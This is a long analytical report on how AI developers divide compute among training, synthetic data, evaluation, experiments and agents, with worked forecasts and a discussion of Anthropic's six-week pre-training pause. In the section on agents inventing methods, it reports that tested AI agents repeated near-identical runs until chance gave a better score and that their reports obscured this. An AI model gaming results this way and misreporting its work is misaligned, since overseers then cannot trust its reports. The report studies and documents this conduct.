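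Olmo 3's developers relied on synthetic data much more. They used 4.9 million chip-hours to generate it. Judging by the project's energy figures, this took roughly as much energy as all the final runs together. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no AI-generated text in pre-training, so the share of compute for synthetic data can differ greatly even between developers of similar models.

When a developer buys data, its compute log can leave out the compute used to make that data. *LeAct* records less than one chip-hour for making the first set of examples for one poker game, compared with 4 to 8 hours for its other games, because Claude models wrote the poker examples on Anthropic's chips.

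The number of examples is also a poor guide to compute. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL and used their answers as a dataset to train a single final model. Helpfulness and safety examples made up 33% of this dataset but only 2% of its tokens, because answers to mathematics and coding problems were much longer.

### What evaluation costs

Leading developers rarely publish how much of their compute they use for evaluation. Evidence from open projects suggests that the share can be small when a team tests one model once, but large when it tests many versions.

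The compute needed for an evaluation depends heavily on the test's format. During pre-training, Ettinger and colleagues compare small models by measuring the probability each assigns to a known correct answer. The model only has to process existing text, which a chip can do quickly. A reasoning model has to generate a long answer, and often many of them. R1's developers sampled up to 64 answers to each question to get a stable average.

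On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, they sampled 16 answers per question. If each answer averages 10,000 tokens, one test of a model of R1's size takes 80 million tokens and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 5% utilisation, this is 33 H800-hours. Testing 50 checkpoints would take about 1,700 H800-hours, or 4% of the GPU time DeepSeek used to train R1. Ten benchmarks of this size would take 40%. Developers can reduce the total by using fewer samples or benchmarks for intermediate checkpoints.

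The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter model with four learning rates at once, using 256 chips for each, over 36 hours. It then spent about 12 hours evaluating the results, merging models and confirming the choice of checkpoint. Evaluation accounted for up to a quarter of the two days. Ettinger and colleagues note that evaluation takes a larger share of compute in post-training than in pre-training.

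The figures in *LeAct* are lower. Each round of generating data, scoring it and training on it included one evaluation, which took 5% to 9% of the chip-hours, depending on the game. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test with 32,000 attempts for each of four models. All the evaluation took about 8 chip-hours, compared with 55 for the RL run. The evaluation used little compute because the software could run many attempts together.

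Evaluating agents costs more because they use tools and other programs. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Its 396 runs cost $4,835, or about $12 each. The agents' tokens made up 22% of this, and the rest went to renting chips for their experiments. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tokens cost $15 and chips $1,338, so an estimate based on the model's token price would have missed 99% of the cost.

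A single slow model can also use most of an evaluation's compute. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested robot-control models in simulation and used about 54,000 chip-hours, roughly as many as in the entire training log of *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. One model, MolmoAct, accounted for 87% of them because it wrote out its reasoning before acting. On most machines, one chip ran the model while the others ran simulations, so much of the hardware was probably idle until the model responded.

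For evaluation, 5% to 15% of post-training compute seems a reasonable first estimate for a developer that trains reasoning models. The share could be much higher for a developer that tests many checkpoints on long agent tasks. Evaluation's share of all research compute should be lower, because pre-training needs relatively little evaluation.

### Counting each chip-hour once

Stages such as RL overlap with activities such as generation, so adding their compute figures together counts some compute twice. A table with stages as rows and activities as columns avoids this. The example below divides 1,000 invented units of research compute.

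| Purpose | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 0 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Pre-training experiments | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Final RL run | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| RL experiments | 105 | 20 | 25 | 150 |
| Synthetic data | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Evaluation | 35 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 260 | 50 | 690 | 1,000 |

RL takes 25% of the developer's research compute and generation takes 26%, but these shares overlap because 175 of the 260 units of generation are RL rollouts. A forecaster who listed RL at 250 units and rollouts at another 175 would count the rollouts twice and get a total of 1,175 units instead of 1,000.

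Some items could go in more than one row, so the forecaster has to choose a rule and apply it throughout:

- **Rollouts reused as training data.** A developer may save good rollouts from an RL run and use them to fine-tune another model. Their generation belongs to the RL run. The synthetic-data row should include only the compute for new text and for any extra filtering.
- **Teacher models.** DeepSeek-V3.2's developers trained specialist models with RL in six domains and used them to write data for the final model. The specialists' training fits best under RL, and the writing under synthetic data. If the developer never releases the specialists, a forecaster must also decide whether they are part of the final run or experiments. The choice should match the one made for R1-Zero.
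- **Tests during training.** Regular tests inside an RL run can go under RL or evaluation. Chip-hour logs for a whole run usually include them already, so moving them to evaluation means subtracting them from RL.
- **Purchased inference.** If a developer pays another company for a judge or for synthetic data, the compute runs on the seller's chips and counts as the seller's serving. It belongs in the cost of the model but not in the buyer's use of its own chips. Otherwise, a total for the whole industry would include it twice.

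## Estimating what more research compute buys

Leading developers use most of their research compute for experiments, which improve the methods for building the next model rather than train the models that users see. The result is algorithmic progress, which means a later model needs less training compute to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. To predict how more experiments would change this rate, a forecaster also has to consider the researchers who design them.

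### The research production function

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs, research compute K and labour L:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant and F is research effort. If φ is 1, constant effort yields the same percentage improvement every year, while a φ below 1 means that ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

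Effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The table shows how effort changes if labour grows while compute stays fixed, with γ = 0.5.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
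|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 1 time |

Because the weights are equal, the table also gives the effect of more compute with the same staff. Suppose φ is 1, λ is 0.5 and algorithms currently improve sixfold a year. Ten times the research compute would raise the yearly improvement to about 11-fold if σ is 0.5 and 47-fold if σ is 2.58.

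In the Cobb-Douglas case, a developer that minimises costs spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, so a forecaster can use spending shares as the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 in technological research generally, because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending. AI developers spend a much larger share on compute. At OpenAI, compute made up at least 55% of research and development spending in 2025, which leaves labour a weight of at most about 0.45. At a weight of 0.45, ten times the labour would raise effort 2.8-fold, compared with fivefold at 0.7.

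### Estimating substitution from company data

If developers minimise costs, their response to changing prices reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

When wages double relative to the price of compute, a developer with σ = 2.58 uses six times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a commercial database and wages from accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. They took compute prices from chip rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

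That version treats every FLOP of research compute as equally useful, but larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. They then estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value has no meaning in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

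The same history can produce both results. Suppose wages stay level, the price of compute falls to a quarter, and both compute per researcher and compute per frontier run grow 36-fold. If research compute is measured in FLOP, a fourfold change in relative prices has led to a 36-fold rise in compute per researcher, so σ is about 2.6. If it is measured in experiments that grow in proportion to frontier runs, each experiment costs nine times as much, but the number per researcher hasn't changed, so σ is zero.

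Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Later figures from Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI's experiments and other research used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong one would matter little, because it would change only the constant in the regression. But a fixed ratio also implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number.

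The first estimate also varies, falling to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the first estimate is above it. A forecaster should probably try values both above and below 1.

The choice matters most for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI able to replace human researchers improves algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, this happens when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

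### Whether compute will be the limit

Those who expect compute to limit progress argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas at large scale, however well they choose them. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that many past improvements were worth more at larger scales, which supports this argument because small tests would miss much of that value. OpenAI said in September 2026 that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

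Developers can also move only a limited amount of compute into research. Anthropic already uses about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal work, so reassigning every chip that serves customers would increase the compute for that work by only half.

The opposing argument is that more labour can produce better ideas and better-designed experiments, and can replace large tests with small ones. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over reliably, a developer can run 1,000 tests with the compute of one frontier-scale test. Whitfill and Wu reply that a fixed advantage like this changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to become better than people at extrapolating from small tests. Better algorithms don't solve the problem either, because they make frontier runs more productive as well as experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments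 stays the same.

Human labour could also continue to limit the pace of research for some time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits experimental compute and models research tasks as complements, so tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast.

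### How well AI chooses experiments

Choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more compute, so it helps most when compute is the main constraint. With σ = 0.5, ten times the labour raises effort 1.8-fold. If the researchers also learned 2.3 times as much from each chip-hour, effort would rise 3.7-fold.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of efficiency on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models. The model or human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the expert baseline. A model that matched the baseline's final score after 20 chip-hours would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the expert baseline's efficiency (95%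 interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about $282 a run compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns within each run could explain the difference. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time. The efficiency trend therefore overstates how fast final scores are improving.

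The tasks were also easier to measure than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although the experts had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The 2.3 figure also measures time saved on one chip. A developer that runs many experiments in parallel has fewer chances to use one result in designing the next.

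Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the interval includes no gain, and total costs rose by 53%. By a rough calculation, this is an extra $140 a run to save 11 chip-hours, worth $28 at their price of $2.50 an hour. The trade loses money on one chip, but if each experiment used 100 chips and needed no more thinking, it would save chip time worth about $2,800.

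They also added their efficiency trend to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directed every experiment and developers spent nothing on human researchers, algorithmic progress would sustain itself across most of the model's range of values for researcher quality. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI's experiments almost certainly exceeded that share in 2025, so the first result depends on removing nearly all human labour from research.

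### When agents have to find the idea

TasteVal gives models a problem and a score to improve. Agents have done much worse when they had to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a post-training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times TasteVal's limit. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% by a more generous assessment, but its method made training slower. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

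Both models wasted compute by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports obscured this. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a related weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between runs and ignored any gain smaller than this variation.

Newer models still failed to match the paper, even though they had probably seen it in training, so the idea was difficult to carry out even for models that knew it. Two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion, though the article presents them only as early evidence.

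These tests cover very few problems, and they don't show that AI can't invent. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 solutions that models submitted, but they found none in the human experts' solutions either. Forty chip-hours may be too little compute for that kind of research. The evidence so far supports forecasting that agents will save compute on well-defined optimisation, but not that they will replace a developer's whole research staff.

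### Counting the compute that agents use

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents different tasks.

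OpenAI also asked research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If both losses would reduce research effort equally, a Cobb-Douglas function gives compute a weight of 0.59 and labour 0.41, and implies that agents raise a team's effort by about 23%. These weights are close to those derived from OpenAI's spending, but the answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade.

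The median is a poor basis for estimating total use because a few researchers use far more than the others. If daily use follows a lognormal distribution, which is common for skewed data, the two published figures imply an average of about $11,400 per researcher per day. A hypothetical staff of 1,000 researchers would then use $4.1 billion of compute a year at list prices. If the compute costs 15% of the list price, close to the ratio of Anthropic's serving costs to its revenue, the total is about $0.6 billion. That would be about 6% of the minimum OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025, though it would soon become a large share if use kept growing by more than 50% a month.

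AI agents make compute accounts harder to interpret because running them for research is a form of inference. A developer may run them on the same chips that serve customers and record the compute as either inference or research, while the experiments they launch probably appear as training. Suppose a developer with 1,000 units of compute moves 100 from experiments to agents. Inference's share rises by 10 percentage points, although research gets as much compute as before. An outsider who assumed that all inference serves customers would wrongly conclude that customers were getting more compute.

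To measure the agents' share and what it returns, outsiders would need:

- chip-hours of internal inference, separated into research and other work
- chip-hours of experiments, separated by whether a person or an agent designed and launched them
- the share of experimental compute that led to a change in a released model's recipe
- progress by similar teams with different amounts of compute and agent use.

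Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The list could provide common categories for the first two. Benchmarks cannot replace these records because, according to METR (2026), most benchmarks have no human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

Activity counts aren't enough either. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that agent use and available compute had both grown, so we can't tell which caused the increase. A randomised trial could separate their effects by giving some teams more compute, some more agents, some both and some neither. If extra agents raised progress by a larger percentage in the teams with extra compute, σ would be below 1.

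## Forecasting with scaling laws and compute budgets

A forecast of a developer's next models combines the methods above in six steps:

1. Project the developer's total compute, and check the projection against its contracts and the world's supply of chips.
2. Choose the shares for serving, for research and for the largest final run.
3. Convert the final run's share into FLOP.
4. Apply a returns curve that matches the question, such as a loss formula for loss or a slope within one model family for general ability.
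5. Add algorithmic progress over the same period.
6. Give every input a range and combine the ranges.

### Current growth rates

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5-fold |
| World capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold |
| World capacity for 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6-fold |

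All five figures come from Epoch AI. The third figure is equivalent to doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has risen from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### A worked forecast

A forecast of how much compute Anthropic's largest final run will use in the year to September 2027 can start from the company's total compute spending. Its filings imply that it spent about $21.7 billion on compute in the previous year. If spending grows from the third-quarter rate at Anthropic's own fourfold pace, it will total $102 billion over the next twelve months. At OpenAI's threefold pace, it will total $83 billion. The low case counts only the compute and infrastructure commitments due in those months, which Digitec's *Anthropic's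 Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* puts at $70 billion.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Effect on FLOP, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $70 billion | $83 billion | $102 billion | 1.5 times |
| Research share | 50% | 60% | 75% | 1.5 times |
| Largest run's share of research compute | 4% | 8% | 16% | 4 times |
| Price per H100-hour | $3.00 | $2.10 | $1.50 | 2 times |
| Utilisation | 10% | 17% | 30% | 3 times |
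| Size of largest run, FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.7 × 10²⁷ | 52 times |

The middle value of 8% is roughly the share of OpenAI's 2024 research compute that went to GPT-4.5's final run. Utilisation is lower than for pre-training alone because a final run now includes a lot of RL. In the middle case, the run costs $4.0 billion and takes 1.9 billion chip-hours, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents for four months. Those chips are a seventh of the fleet that $83 billion would rent, so the result is at least physically plausible.

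The full range is too wide, because the five inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high at once. If the ends of each range are treated as 10th and 90th percentiles and the inputs vary independently, the 80% interval is about 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The top of this interval is 7 times the bottom, compared with 52 times for the full range. Forecasters usually calculate such intervals with random draws, as in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Inputs that move together need to be drawn jointly, since a chip shortage, for example, could raise prices and shrink the research share at the same time.

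### From FLOP to ability

Growth is easier to forecast than the absolute size of a run, because constant errors in price, utilisation and shares cancel out. If those inputs stay the same, the largest run grows as fast as spending, or 3.8-fold in the middle case. This adds 0.23 units of general ability, based on the slope that Ho and colleagues found within the LLaMA families. Sixfold algorithmic progress adds another 0.30, for a total of 0.53. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on the same scale.

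The total is close to the past trend of 0.55 units a year, but this does not test the method, because Ho and colleagues derived their algorithmic estimate from the same trend and slope. The slope and the algorithmic gain also have to vary together. If the slope is 0.28 instead of 0.39, algorithmic progress must have been about 22-fold a year to explain the trend, so the forecast hardly changes. A forecaster who drew the two independently could get anything from 0.33 to 0.89 units a year.

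The next table varies the other inputs. Halving the algorithmic gain means 2.4-fold progress a year, and doubling it means 36-fold.

| What varies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Largest run's share of compute halves or doubles | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithmic gain halves or doubles | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The size of the final run depends most on its share of compute, while the model's ability depends most on algorithmic progress. There is some reason to favour the upper half of the range, because WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

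### The limit set by world supply

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the developer's share increases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustrative scenario, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

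Once they run out of room, their growth depends on how many chips the world produces. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending has recently grown that fast. Five large technology companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Another doubling would raise the annual rate from $920 billion to over $1.8 trillion, and four of the five already spend more than their operations bring in.

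Forecasts that look more than two or three years ahead should therefore assume that a developer's compute growth slows towards the world's rate. In the worked forecast, growth of 2.5-fold instead of fourfold would lower the yearly gain in ability by about 0.08 units. This loss is modest but recurs every year, and running fewer experiments could also slow algorithmic progress.

Demand from users adds to the pressure. Emberson and Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the supply of tokens is growing 3- to 4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, though they warn that the two are hard to compare. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds faster growth in supply for agents. Capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold, nearly twice as much as raw computing power, but still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

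Prices and revenue also point to a shortage. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. Use cannot outgrow supply, so higher prices, usage limits or smaller models have to close the gap between demand and supply. Developers will also be tempted to move chips from research to serving, so the low case above allows for a research share of 50%.

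### Looking back at "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027". Its supplement on compute, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected how a leading developer would divide its compute, and based that developer on OpenAI.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
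| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The forecast totals have been fairly accurate. Dean expected the leading company to average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI's average was about 900,000. The forecast for the world's stock at the end of 2025 was 18 million. Epoch AI now estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

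The forecast serving shares were reasonable too. OpenAI's actual share was about 26% in 2024, below the forecast, and between 41% and 50% in 2025, above it. Anthropic's was 27% in the first half of 2026, close to the forecast.

The forecast was much less accurate about the split within research. Dean forecast that training runs would take 40% of compute, but Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Dean's category may include large trial runs that Denain and Wu count as experiments, which would explain some of the gap. But Dean forecast only 4% for experiments, and described this part of the forecast as a best guess.

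An error in the training share causes a proportional error in the FLOP estimate. For a run between July 2025 and February 2026, Dean multiplied a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by a company share of 9% and a training share of 40%, and got 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With a training share of 7%, the same calculation gives 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast growth rate of runs is less affected, because errors that stay constant over time cancel out.

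The compute shares for late 2027 depend on AI taking over most research by then. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the conditions described for late 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029.

### What a six-week delay changes

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause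 delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) belongs to a line of forecasts based on effective compute, which it traces back to work by Ajeya Cotra in 2020. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress, which is how many times more compute would have produced the same improvement with the old algorithms. In these forecasts, AI gains an ability when effective compute reaches the level that ability requires. If a company pauses one pre-training run, most of the inputs to effective compute keep growing, because the company continues its research and keeps adding chips.

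A simplified calculation shows how this can shrink six weeks to a few days. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, then after six weeks Anthropic has 17% more compute and its methods are 23% more efficient. A run that would have taken 90 days in November then takes 62 days to reach the same ability, so it finishes 14 days late instead of 42. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, researchers lose two to three days of progress by working with the previous model for those 14 days. The 20% is an assumption, so the match with the published figure is partly luck.

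Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|
| Research continues, and only its pace matters | 2–3 days |
| Research continues, but the dangerous ability needs this particular model | 14 days |
| Chips and methods stop improving during the delay | 42 days |

Only the first row reflects the AI Futures Project's result, and the others extend the simplified calculation. The 14-day figure would also be higher if Anthropic could not use its new chips or methods in the run immediately.

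According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing but expects it to make up for only some of the delay. The modelled result implies that about 94% of the delay disappears. The two statements may refer to different dates, since a model can be released weeks late while the abilities of later models are delayed by only days.

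The modelled figure covers only the pause in pre-training. UA.News also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. If that slowed its capabilities research by 5% for a year, Anthropic would lose 18 days of progress, several times the loss from the pause.

A rule that slows research repeatedly has a larger effect than a single delayed training run. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, Lifland's estimates are about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar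 work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's group and finds that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Research would still continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Because returns to compute diminish, cutting compute also sets a developer back by less time than the size of the cut suggests, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. With the slope used above, halving the compute of a final run loses 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the past rate. The loss would be larger if the developer also halved its experiments.

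Anthropic's next model will provide a partial check on how much the pause in pre-training slowed progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's trend in pre-training loss over time. If the delayed model's loss matches the trend for its later date, better methods and extra chips will have made up for the pause. If the loss only matches the trend for the original date, the full six weeks will have been lost. Pre-training loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning (RL), so neither result would establish when dangerous abilities will arrive.
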